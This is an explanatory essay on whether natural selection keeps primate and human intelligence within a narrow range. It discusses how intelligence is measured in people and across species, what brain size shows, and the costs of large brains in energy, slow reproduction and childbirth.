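# How far natural selection confines primate intelligence, and whether intelligence far beyond the human range is plausible

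## What it means to compare the intelligence of species and of people

Primates are the order of mammals that includes lemurs, monkeys, apes and humans. They have larger brains for their body size than all other animals. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, put this first among the facts that a theory of primate evolution has to explain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection enlarges an organ only while doing so produces a net increase in surviving offspring. Some authors draw the strong conclusion from such facts that selection and ecology keep intelligence within a small range, with humans at or near the top (the narrow-band claim).

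The claim combines two questions. The first, about history and ecology, is what range of intelligence natural selection produces in primates. The second is what range could exist at all, whether or not selection would ever produce it. No land animal runs at 200 kilometres an hour, which is good evidence about legs, muscles and the speed of prey, but not about cars. We can treat a limit on what selection produces as a limit on what is possible only if we can show that it comes from something every intelligent system shares.

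Both questions depend on our being able to say when one mind is more intelligent than another, and by how much. This is harder than it looks, and the difficulty differs for people and for species.

### g and IQ

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and reach goals across many kinds of problem. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions meant to cover machines as well. Psychologists study intelligence through correlations between test scores. When Charles Spearman introduced the idea of general intelligence, he observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a technique that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying variables, extracts one large factor from such results, called g. According to Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, g accounts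 for roughly half of the variance in human performance, and almost all cognitive tasks correlate positively with it.

Spearman's general factor of intelligence, g, is derived from differences between people and is not a substance that each person has in some amount. In a population of identical geniuses there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, though everyone in it would be highly intelligent. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes this point about g, which describes a sample of a population and does not measure how general any one mind is. Ability scores from modern test theory have the same problem. They are relative to the population used to estimate them, so scores from two populations are not properly comparable even if both took the same tests.

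IQ inherits this, and adds a problem of its own. An IQ is a rank in a population, which test designers convert to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean). If a person scores above a fraction $p$ of the population, then

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rank into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, is the rank of about one person in 740. For 160 the figure is one in about 32,000. A test designer who samples 3,000 people can therefore expect four of them above 145 and probably none above 160, so that higher scores rest on extrapolation. With eight billion people alive, the top rank of all corresponds to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 250 would be the rank of one person in roughly $10^{23}$, and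 no population of that size has ever existed.

So "a primate with an IQ of 250" has no defined meaning unless someone supplies another scale. Equal steps in IQ also do not stand for equal steps in ability, just as finishing places in a race do not show how many seconds separated the runners. The IQ scale therefore cannot describe minds far above the human range, which is a problem for both sides of the argument, but this does not show that such minds are impossible.

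### G, the factor across species

Comparative psychologists cannot give IQ tests to animals such as lemurs, so they have looked for a factor across species, called G, that reflects a tendency for species that do well on one kind of cognitive measure to do well on others. The most influential attempt for primates is *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011).

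They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They added published counts of a fifth behaviour, tactical deception. A much-studied species will have more reports of every behaviour, so they used regression to adjust the counts for the number of publications about each species. They also discarded most cases that would have counted as two behaviours, such as an innovative use of a tool. This left 62 species with at least one report.

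All five measures were positively correlated with one another, with pairwise correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. They need not have been correlated if primate minds consisted of separate modules, each shaped by selection for its own problem. A principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the measures that captures as much of the variation as possible, found a single dominant component that explained 65% of the variance. With five unrelated measures, the figure would have been not much more than 20%. Allowing for shared ancestry, so that close relatives no longer counted as independent evidence, reduced the share to 53%, but all five behaviours still loaded on the one component.

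Reader and colleagues checked whether these field counts are related to performance in laboratory tests by comparing their G scores with an index that the psychologist Robert Deaner and his collaborators had compiled from many different tasks. The correlation was 0.60 across 18 kinds of primate and about 0.48 after accounting for shared ancestry. This is real support from an independent method, but the sample was small and the corrected correlation only just reached statistical significance. At that correlation, G accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in laboratory scores.

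Observation bias could distort these scores, because a field worker may record an odd behaviour as an innovation in a chimpanzee but overlook it in a lemur. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and got equivalent results. They also found no significant difference between the average scores of prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives) and those of monkeys, although one would expect a difference if observers favoured the species they thought clever.

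A more serious problem is that the counts are concentrated in a few lineages. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) account for 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use, and that the skew remains after correction for research effort. Dunbar and Shultz similarly object that most primate species show no innovation and a few show a lot. G therefore seems better for identifying exceptional lineages than for ranking the many species near the bottom. Those lineages are still informative, because high scores appear separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. In Reader and colleagues' reconstruction, high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times.

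Laboratory tests avoid the problem of reporting but can be unfair, since a task may suit one species' hands, eyes or temperament better than another's. Their results are also less tidy. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons took the same physical and social tests, and the differences between the species were specific to certain domains. In another experiment, by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, one factor was not enough to describe the differences among individual chimpanzees. Herrmann's group had also found that two-and-a-half-year-old children performed much like adult chimpanzees on physical problems and far better on social ones. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, they took this as evidence against a general difference in intelligence. If they are right, at least part of the human advantage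 began as a social speciality, and a single number for each species will misrepresent it.

It is unclear whether G and g are the same thing. Across different models of car, engine power goes with both acceleration and top speed, so one factor runs through most measures of performance. One factor may also run through the performance of cars of a single model, but there the cause would be wear. In *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) report a similar proposal about intelligence, that g might reflect the load of harmful mutations individuals carry, while G reflects differences in how species' brains are built. They reject it, citing a correlation of 0.918 between estimates of G and g. That figure holds only for tests on which both individuals and species vary widely, and it comes largely from work by members of the same group.

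Others are more cautious. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, looked for a g factor among individual cotton-top tamarins. But Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, held that interpreting such a factor as general intelligence still needs validation, especially in primates. In a reply to commentators, they nonetheless found it increasingly plausible to equate g with G, the corresponding factor across species. This matters for any argument that extrapolates from differences between people to a different species. Unless G and g share a scale, we cannot say how many IQ points separate a human from a chimpanzee, and there is no unit for measuring "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees".

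### Brain size as a stand-in

Researchers can't test extinct species or observe them in the field, so they use skull volume as a proxy for brain size. There are several ways to make a rough estimate of intelligence from it.

Brain size is the simplest measure of a species' intelligence. The traditional objection is that larger bodies need more nervous tissue to run them, and the usual correction is the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* puts the human quotient at about seven relative to other mammals and about three relative to other primates. It also notes that the quotient ranks capuchins and gorillas in the opposite order from their cognitive ability.

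*Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news release about a study that Deaner led, reports that overall brain size predicts cognitive ability in primates and relative brain size does not. In an account from Grand Valley State University, his employer, Deaner said that correcting completely for body size was almost certainly a mistake, but that some correction was probably necessary, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

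*A farewell to EQ* estimates how much to correct brain size for body size by using species in which males are much larger than females. If the sexes are about equally intelligent, the extra brain of the larger sex shows how much more brain a larger body needs. The resulting exponent is about 0.27, while the theories behind the traditional correction predict 0.67 or 0.75. With an exponent of 0.67, an animal ten times as heavy would need a brain 4.7 times as large to run its body, compared with 1.9 times as large with an exponent of 0.27. The smaller correction also fits the results of cognitive studies better than the encephalization quotient does.

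The link between brain size and performance on cognitive tests is weaker outside the primates. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest experiment, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In one task, the animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food it could see, instead of bumping into the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. But *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that the correlation is significant only among anthropoids (monkeys and apes), not in the other mammals. Birds are a stronger exception. On a test of this kind they did as well as primates with much larger brains, as Chappell (2016) discusses in *Bird brains*.

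One response is to count neurons. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which compiles counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, shows that neuron density falls as brains get larger, so volume overstates the difference in neuron number between large and small brains. Some researchers regard forebrain neuron number as the best available proxy for cognition in birds and mammals. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* disputes this, arguing that the correlation with performance is too noisy to support inferences about behaviour, especially between distant relatives whose brains are organised differently.

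Within primates, the best-supported predictor of intelligence is absolute brain size, perhaps with a small correction for body size, but the relationship is loose. In the data of Reader and colleagues, the volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, accounts for 55% of the variation in G across species, but only 19% after correcting for shared ancestry. A limit on brain size would therefore not necessarily limit intelligence as tightly.

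### How hominin brains grew

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. About three million years ago, *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, close in size to a great ape's. Modern humans and Neanderthals reached about 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. This rough tripling is the main pattern that a theory of limits has to accommodate, but it did not occur in every hominin species. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated tools.

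*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether brains grew gradually or in jumps when new species arose. It uses 285 fossil cranial capacities and splits the effect of time into two variables, the average date of each species and each specimen's distance in time from that average. The model can therefore separate a tendency for later species to have larger brains from a tendency for later members of the same species to have them. After accounting for body mass, only the trend within species was significant, and it was steeper in more recent species. The number of branching events in a species' ancestry did not predict brain size.

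The result is fairly robust to doubts about dates and family trees, because the team ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data. The body mass data are weaker, because 184 of the 285 specimens had no estimate of their own and the team drew values for them at random from the range for the species. Other researchers also see less steady growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period of relative stasis. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also emphasizes repeated stasis, and mentions a recent shrinkage from a late Paleolithic average of 1,499 millilitres. The disagreement may partly come from method, since a single slope for each species cannot show a pause partway through its history. Growth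 did not level off in either account as brains approached the modern size. The shrinkage came afterwards, and it alone does not show whether brains had reached a limit or conditions had changed.

*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) examined 1,504 species and found that brain mass plotted against body mass on logarithmic axes follows a curve that flattens in larger mammals. Biologists had long drawn it as a straight line. Brain size changes by about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This might suggest a ceiling, but the cause is unknown. Accounting for metabolic rate or the efficiency of the brain's wiring did not remove the curvature, and birds show it too.

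Brain mass rises less steeply relative to body mass in larger animals, but it keeps rising along the whole curve. This flattening would confine primates only if they had to evolve larger bodies to get larger brains, and brain size has evolved more independently of body size in primates than in any other group. Venditti and colleagues found that brain mass rose on over 80% of the branches of the primate tree, while body mass rose on fewer than 65%. On the branch that leads to humans, relative brain mass evolved 23 times faster than the mammalian background rate.

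### The selection optimum

Why would growth of this kind ever stop? The standard answer in evolutionary biology does not need a wall. Let $x$ be the size of a brain, $B(x)$ the reproduction that it brings its owner and $C(x)$ the reproduction that it costs. Selection favours a larger brain as long as a little more of it brings more than it costs, and a smaller one in the opposite case. It comes to rest at the selection optimum $x^*$, where marginal benefit equals marginal cost:

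$$B'(x^*) = C'(x^*)$$

Beyond that point $C$ has to rise faster than $B$, or the balance would not be stable. Dunbar and Shultz insist on distinguishing the reasons for having a large brain from the constraints on having one. The candidate reasons (finding food and managing social life) belong to $B$, and the constraints (energy supply and slow development) belong to $C$. A species that overcomes a constraint can support a larger brain, but it will evolve one only if the larger brain is also useful.

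Both curves measure only offspring. A primate with a brain well above $x^*$ might think better than any of its relatives but leave fewer descendants, so an optimum alone is evidence about what selection produces, not about what can exist.

The optimal brain size also changes with the environment. A richer diet makes each extra gram of brain less of a burden, and a harder social world may make it more beneficial. The shift can be large. If the benefit grows with the square root of brain size and the burden grows in direct proportion to it, halving the burden per gram quadruples the optimum. The real curves are unknown, but the example shows why the best brain size in one habitat is a poor guide to the best size in another.

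The fossil rates fit this picture reasonably well. Gingerich estimates a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists measure in living populations. A hundred such changes in one direction would total 15 standard deviations. Since hominin brains took millions of years to triple, most of the changes must have cancelled out, as they would in populations that stayed close to a slowly moving optimum.

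However, selection may not have acted directly on brain size. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which brains expand to human size without direct selection for larger brains. Selection instead acts on the late development of ovarian follicles, which is genetically correlated with brain size. The correlation arises when individuals experience a challenging ecology and something like cumulative culture. If the model is right, costs and benefits balance across all the linked traits together, so a species' brain size need not be the size that would be best if the brain were considered alone.

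## What a larger brain costs in food, childbirth and slow reproduction

The cost curve $C(x)$ measures lost offspring. A large brain reduces the number of offspring only indirectly, because it uses food, takes years to grow and has to pass through the mother's pelvis at birth. Any of these could hold a primate at a selection optimum. How strongly each one limits brain size depends on what the animal eats, who feeds its young and, for humans since the last century, whether a surgeon can deliver the baby.

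### The brain's share of the energy budget

Adult humans spend 20 to 25% of their resting metabolism, the energy the body uses at rest, on the brain, according to Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013) in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Other monkeys and apes spend about 8%, and most mammals 3 to 4%. *The atlas of StW 573*, which examines an *Australopithecus* skeleton, gives estimates of 27.0% for humans, 9.7% for chimpanzees and 6.0 to 7.5% for the fossil.

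Children's brains use a far larger share of the body's resting energy, although the estimates conflict. Judaš and colleagues repeat older figures of 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds, which would make the burden heaviest at birth. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues used brain scans to calculate glucose use from birth to adulthood. They found that the share rose from between 50 and 60% at birth to 66% in childhood, when the brain was using 43% of all the energy the child needed in a day. The newer figures probably deserve more weight, since PET scans measure glucose uptake directly.

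Kuzawa's group also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when the brain's demand for energy is highest, and that growth speeds up again as demand falls towards puberty. We would expect this pattern if the body delayed growth to feed the brain, but it isn't proof, because growth and brain demand could both follow the same developmental timetable. Kuzawa argued in Harvard's *Inquiry & Impact* that as childhood learning took more energy over human evolution, it slowed growth and delayed maturity.

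Most organs can run on less energy during a famine, but the brain needs a steady supply. Animals maintain that supply even while they starve, and an interruption usually does lasting damage to a developing brain. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) therefore expect brain size to depend on how well a species copes with its worst season as well as on its average food supply.

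Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, whatever its size. She estimated this use at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, from data on six species of rodents and primates whose glucose use per neuron differed by only 40%. A human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would use 516 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in 150 grams of dry rice.

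That figure is an average over neurons that use very different amounts of energy. *From fossils to mind*, a review of human brain evolution, reports that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 80% of the neurons but uses only 10% of the energy, while the cerebral cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%. Cortical neurons therefore use about three times the average, or 18 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The average works for comparing primates because their cortex and cerebellum have enlarged in step with each other. It would underestimate the energy needs of a lineage in which only the cortex enlarged.

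### Does some other organ pay?

Humans have a resting metabolism that is about normal for a mammal of our weight, even though our brains use so much energy. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler offered an explanation in 1995, called the expensive tissue hypothesis. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that our ancestors moved to food that was easier to digest, which allowed the gut to shrink and left more energy for the brain.

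If this is a general rule, mammals with large brains for their bodies should have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this prediction on 100 species, 23 of them primates, in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*. They subtracted fat from body mass before comparing organs with it, because a fat animal's organs would otherwise all look small for its weight. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) reports that they found no negative correlation between the size of the brain and that of the digestive tract, or of the heart, lungs, kidneys, spleen or liver.

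This is strong evidence against a general trade-off between brain and gut. It doesn't rule out one in the human line, because a correlation across 100 species could easily miss a single case. There is also some evidence of trade-offs with other tissues. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that female Pacific seaweed pipefish with larger brains store less fat around their organs. Breeding experiments on guppies also suggest that larger brains have drawbacks.

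The broader expensive brain hypothesis remains viable even though the narrow one failed. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik, two of the three researchers who ran the test on 100 mammals, had proposed it in 2009. It holds that a species can grow a larger brain only by taking in more energy or by spending less on growth, reproduction or other organs. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a review that found extensive support for it. But the hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows so many ways of meeting the brain's energy needs. If a species' brain grew and its gut did not shrink, the species may have eaten better or bred more slowly. The hypothesis becomes testable when it specifies which of these happened.

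Humans may have fuelled their larger brains partly by taking in more energy. A species can have a normal resting metabolic rate and still use an unusually large amount of energy in total. In *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022) follow earlier research in holding that our ancestors became able to use more total energy than other apes. A species that can do this has less need to shrink other parts of the body to support a larger brain.

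Muscle is another tissue where the body might save energy for the brain, since it accounts for about a fifth of resting metabolism in men and for much more during exercise. Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, tested whether brain and muscle compete for energy over minutes instead of generations. They recruited 62 male student rowers at Cambridge. In one session each man rowed as hard as he could for three minutes on a machine. In another he looked at a screen of 75 words for three minutes and then wrote down as many as he could remember. In a third he did both at once, with a new list of words. The sessions were a week apart, and the order varied from man to man.

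Both performances fell when the men combined the tasks. Average power fell from 390 watts to 340, and the average number of words recalled from 29.1 to 26.3. On average, each man's power fell by 12.6% and his recall by 9.7%. Longman and colleagues see the smaller fall in recall as support for the "selfish brain" hypothesis, that the brain gets its glucose before other organs do.

The difference between the two losses only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and which loss is larger depends on how rowing performance is measured. Power on a rowing machine rises with the cube of speed, so a man who loses 12.6% of his power loses only about 4% of his speed, and by that measure memory declined more. Power is the better measure for a theory about energy, but the experimenters did not measure glucose or oxygen, and divided attention could explain the whole result. The experiment shows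 that hard physical and mental work interfere with each other, but it is weak evidence about what shaped the brain over millions of years.

### How many hours of eating a brain requires

The most explicit attempt to derive a limit on brain size from energy supply is *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012). It calculates how long a primate on raw food would have to eat each day to support a given body size and number of neurons.

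Let $M$ be body mass in kilograms, $N$ the number of neurons in billions and $H$ the hours spent feeding. The animal breaks even when

$$25.35\,H\,M^{0.526} = 70\,M^{0.75} + 6N.$$

The left side is the day's energy intake. It is based on data from 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, and implies that larger animals take in more per hour. On the right, the first term is a standard formula for a mammal's resting energy needs, and the second is the energy its neurons use. A body's needs rise faster with size (exponent 0.75) than its hourly intake does (0.526), so very large primates run short of feeding time even without counting the brain's needs. At ten hours of feeding a day, the most that gorillas do, the largest possible body would weigh 313 kilograms.

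For a 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons, the body needs about 1,694 kilocalories and the brain 516. The formula gives an hourly intake of 237 kilocalories, so this person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day. The equation also gives the largest affordable brain for each length of feeding day:

| Hours of feeding per day | Most neurons affordable | Body mass at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
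| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

An animal heavier than the mass in the last column must have fewer neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel use this to explain why gorillas, which can weigh three times as much as we do, have about a third of our neurons. For its brain to be 2% of its body mass, as ours is, a gorilla would need 122 billion more neurons and over two more hours of feeding a day, on top of the eight or so it already spends. *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis* would have needed a little over seven hours, close to living great apes, while *Homo erectus* would have needed more than eight and later humans more than nine. The proposed solution is cooking, which softens food and raises the energy that the body gets from it.

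Some independent evidence suggests that the energy apes get from food limits their brain size. Orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. Those on Borneo, where the food is poorer, have smaller skulls than those on Sumatra.

The calculation is weaker than its precise figures suggest. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel did not measure hourly intakes directly. They divided each species' estimated energy needs by its observed feeding hours, then cited the model's roughly correct feeding hours for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans as support. Some of that agreement was inevitable because the intakes were derived from observed hours. The formula for energy needs also describes a resting animal. If we raise the body's needs and the hourly intake by half to allow for activity, the brain accounts for a smaller share of the total, and the estimated human feeding time falls from 9.3 hours a day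 to 8.6. As National Geographic pointed out when the study appeared, gorillas also eat a lot of leaves and need longer to get the same energy from them, and a move to meat might explain larger human brains without any cooking.

Cornélio and colleagues argued that the growth of the human brain did not depend on cooking. They assumed that a species can improve its hourly yield of food, rather than treating that yield as fixed by body mass. At 500 kilocalories an hour, they argue, a 70-kilogram human could support 100 billion neurons on about five hours of foraging a day. Their own equation gives closer to six, which is still far less than nine. They note that the San of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania forage for three to five hours a day and bring in between 430 and 1,000 kilocalories an hour. But both peoples cook and hunt with good weapons, and *Homo erectus* may have been much less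 efficient.

Their archaeological argument is better. *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres or more by 1.8 million years ago. The oldest site with clear evidence that hominins controlled fire, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, is only about 790,000 years old. Older traces of burning exist, but lightning could have caused them. In their data, brain size rose steadily for four million years, and accounting for the evidence of fire did not describe the trend any better. Ancient fires often leave no trace, so hominins may have cooked earlier, but the claim that cooking started the expansion still depends on fires that archaeologists have not found.

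Cornélio and colleagues also fed mice either raw or roasted beef. The two groups kept similar weights, although the mice on roasted beef ate more. An earlier experiment by Rachel Carmody and colleagues had found that mice benefited from cooked meat and tubers. Cornélio's repeat lasted only four days and tested only meat, in an animal with no history of cooking, so it does not settle whether humans benefit.

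Cooking was probably not needed for the early growth of hominin brains, though it may have helped with the later growth. Both sides agree that energy mattered but disagree about how our ancestors got more of it. The reply suggests meat, seeds and stone tools that reduced chewing. The agreement matters more to the narrow-band claim than the dispute does, because the calculated limit applies to an ape that eats what apes eat. Doubling the human number of neurons would require another 516 kilocalories a day. Such an ape would need over two more hours of feeding to get them, while a forager who gathers 500 kilocalories an hour would need about one.

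### Why large-brained species breed slowly

Better food for adults does not remove the energy demands of growing a brain. A young animal has to feed its brain long before that brain is good enough to find the food, which van Schaik and colleagues describe as a bootstrapping problem. A young mammal's brain is large for its body and uses more energy per gram than an adult's, because it is still forming and pruning connections. The young animal is also small and inexperienced, and adults push it away from the best feeding places. If it had to find all its own food, it would spend years using more energy than it took in.

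Parents make up the loss, and the timing of brain growth fits this well. Mammal brains have nearly finished growing by weaning. Birds fed in the nest end up with larger brains for their size than birds that find their own food from the day they hatch, even though the self-feeding birds hatch with better-developed brains. In fishes, whose parents mostly provide only the yolk, brain growth slows soon after hatching.

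A mother cannot give the next infant the resources she uses to raise this one. Many comparative studies have found that larger-brained species take longer to reach adulthood, and mothers who carry and nurse for longer have longer gaps between births. How long a mother invests in her infant seems to matter more than the rate at which she does so. Robert Martin's maternal energy hypothesis originally linked brain size to the mother's metabolic rate, but this rate does not predict newborn brain size in a large sample of mammals. Longer pregnancies are associated with more brain growth before birth, and longer nursing with more growth after it. Humans fit the pattern, since our brains reach their size mostly by growing for longer rather than unusually fast.

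Populations that breed slowly take longer to recover from a disaster. As Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues recount, Isler and van Schaik studied this in 536 species of placental mammals. They estimated each species' $r_{max}$, the fastest rate at which its population can grow, from its reproductive lifespan and the number of young a female has per year. Species with larger brains had a lower $r_{max}$. Isler and van Schaik concluded that some lineages run into a "grey ceiling", a brain size above which they reproduce too slowly to recover from their losses.

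A simple model shows where such a ceiling comes from. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes every $T$ years and leaves a fraction $s$ of the population alive. In between, the population grows at its maximum rate. It persists in the long run only if

$$r_{max} > \frac{\ln(1/s)}{T}.$$

If one animal in ten survives a catastrophe that comes once a century, the population must be able to grow by at least 2.3% a year to recover before the next one. A species whose brain slows its growth to 2% will eventually disappear, even if it does very well in ordinary times. If the same catastrophe comes every two centuries, 1.2% is enough. The ceiling on brain size therefore depends on how dangerous the environment is as well as on how much the brain slows growth.

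Intelligence can also change $s$ and $T$. Van Schaik and colleagues cite evidence that primates and birds with larger brains have more stable populations, and they infer a lower risk of local extinction. A clever animal may remember where to find water in a drought, or switch to a food it normally ignores. Estimates of $r_{max}$ leave out this lower risk because they measure how fast a population could grow, not how often it collapses. So a low $r_{max}$ alone does not show that a species is close to its ceiling.

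Help with raising children also lifts the grey ceiling, by letting mothers give birth more often. When fathers, grandmothers or older siblings feed a weaned child, the mother can become pregnant again while that child's brain is still growing. Chimpanzee mothers usually give birth every five or six years. Women in foraging societies do so every three or four, although their children's brains grow to more than three times the size and the children depend on adults for much longer. Isler and van Schaik estimated birth intervals and population doubling times for extinct hominins, and the results depended on whether they assumed mothers had help. They argued that shared care in early *Homo* allowed our line to pass the grey ceiling.

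The shared care that let humans sustain the largest brains of any primate may have evolved for another reason. Judaš and colleagues follow the anthropologist Barry Bogin, who holds that human childhood, the years after weaning when others provide the food, spread because it let mothers have more children. On this view, the extra time for brain growth and learning was a useful by-product.

In 2023 Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues tried to test the grey ceiling against how long species have survived. They assembled a family tree of living and extinct primates and compared each species' G with the length of its branch, the time from its origin to its extinction or to the present. Higher-G species had shorter branches, and the team concluded that these species do not persist as long, as the grey ceiling predicts.

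The weakest point is G itself, which the team inferred from brain volume for the 68 extinct species. Brain volume predicts G poorly even in living apes. A western gorilla has a brain of about 490 cubic centimetres and a G score of 0.02, close to the primate average. *Paranthropus robustus*, an extinct hominin with a brain of 493 cubic centimetres, receives an estimated score of 1.47. For the fossils, then, the finding is about large brains, because there is no separate measure of their intelligence.

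Branch length is also a doubtful measure of survival. A living species' branch ends at the present, so a short one shows that the species is young, not that it will die out soon. The team also found that higher-G lineages split into new species more often, which shortens the branches even if no species dies out sooner. Anthropologists have studied hominins more closely than other fossil primates and may have divided them into more species, which would also shorten their branches. The result is compatible with a grey ceiling but is not much evidence for one. *Homo sapiens* has some of the largest brains in the sample and a population of eight billion, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed limit.

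### Childbirth

A human baby's head is almost as wide as the canal it has to pass through. Before modern medicine, a baby that got stuck would often die, and the mother might die too, leaving her unable to have more children. Selection against such births must have been strong, so it is surprising that they are still fairly common.

The classic explanation for why human babies are born so helpless is the obstetrical dilemma, a term the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn introduced in 1960. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but a large-brained baby needs a wide one. According to this account, humans evolved to give birth early, while the baby's head still fits. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in a chimpanzee, and human babies are correspondingly helpless.

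Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this in 2012. Human pregnancy lasts about five weeks longer than we would expect for a primate of our body size. They proposed that the mother's metabolism sets the date of birth. For months at a time, people can use energy at only about two to two and a half times their resting rate, and a woman near the end of pregnancy is already at about twice hers. The fetus's needs keep rising steeply, so she would soon be unable to meet them, and birth comes at about the time she reaches her limit.

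They also calculated that a birth canal about three centimetres wider would let through a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's. Some women already have a canal that wide. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues, including Dunsworth's co-author Herman Pontzer, measured the energy that men and women use in walking and running and found that those with wider hips used no more than others. If that is right, the need to walk efficiently does not keep the pelvis narrow. Other disadvantages of a wider pelvis may do so, such as the strain on the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that supports the organs from below and would have a larger gap to span.

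In 2016, Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed the cliff-edge model to explain why selection had not made obstructed birth rare. Larger newborns survive better, and a narrower pelvis may also have advantages, so reproductive success rises as the fit gets tighter, then drops to zero when the baby no longer fits. The model does not depend on what keeps the pelvis narrow.

A simplified version shows why some births still fail at the optimum. Let tightness of fit vary along a bell curve, and let each standard deviation of extra tightness raise reproductive success by a fraction $b$ of its value at the edge. If the whole population shifts slightly towards a tighter fit, every birth short of the edge gains a little and a few births go over. Gains and losses balance when

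$$b\,P = f,$$

where $P$ is the proportion of births that succeed and $f$ is the height of the bell curve at the edge. With $b$ at 7%, the balance comes when 3% of births fail. Mitteroecker and colleagues worked with observed rates of mismatch between baby and pelvis of about 3 to 6%. So a modest benefit from tightness is enough to explain a substantial number of deaths, and those deaths do not show that the pelvis had no room to evolve.

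The most informative recent evidence comes from a 2025 genetic study by Liaoyi Xu and colleagues, who used X-ray scans and DNA from about 31,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. A wider birth canal was associated with slower walking and more pelvic floor disorders, and a narrower one with more obstructed labour. Genetic variants linked to a wide canal also tended to occur with those linked to a wide head, which would make a mother with a large-headed baby more likely to have room for it. The team found no such link between canal width and the length of pregnancy. These are correlations in one modern population, mostly of middle-aged or older people. They suggest that a wide pelvis has disadvantages, perhaps including one in walking that the laboratory study was too small to detect. They do not support the idea that the pelvis determines when babies are born, the claim that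 Dunsworth and colleagues had disputed most directly.

Childbirth limits the size of a newborn's head rather than an adult's brain, which matters for the narrow-band claim. More than 70% of human brain growth already happens after birth. A lineage could evolve larger adult brains without any change in the birth canal if its children's brains grew for longer. Those children would be helpless and need feeding for longer, so the lineage would avoid more difficult births but need more food and reproduce more slowly.

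### What cooking, shared care and surgery have changed

In rich countries, the brain's energy use rarely limits how many children people have. Cooking, farming and trade have made the 516 kilocalories it uses each day cheap, and doubling its size would add only the price of another plate of rice a day. Food can still limit brain growth where children go hungry, because a child's brain can use up to two thirds of the body's resting energy. Those children go hungry because of poverty or conflict, and their brains need no more energy than other children's.

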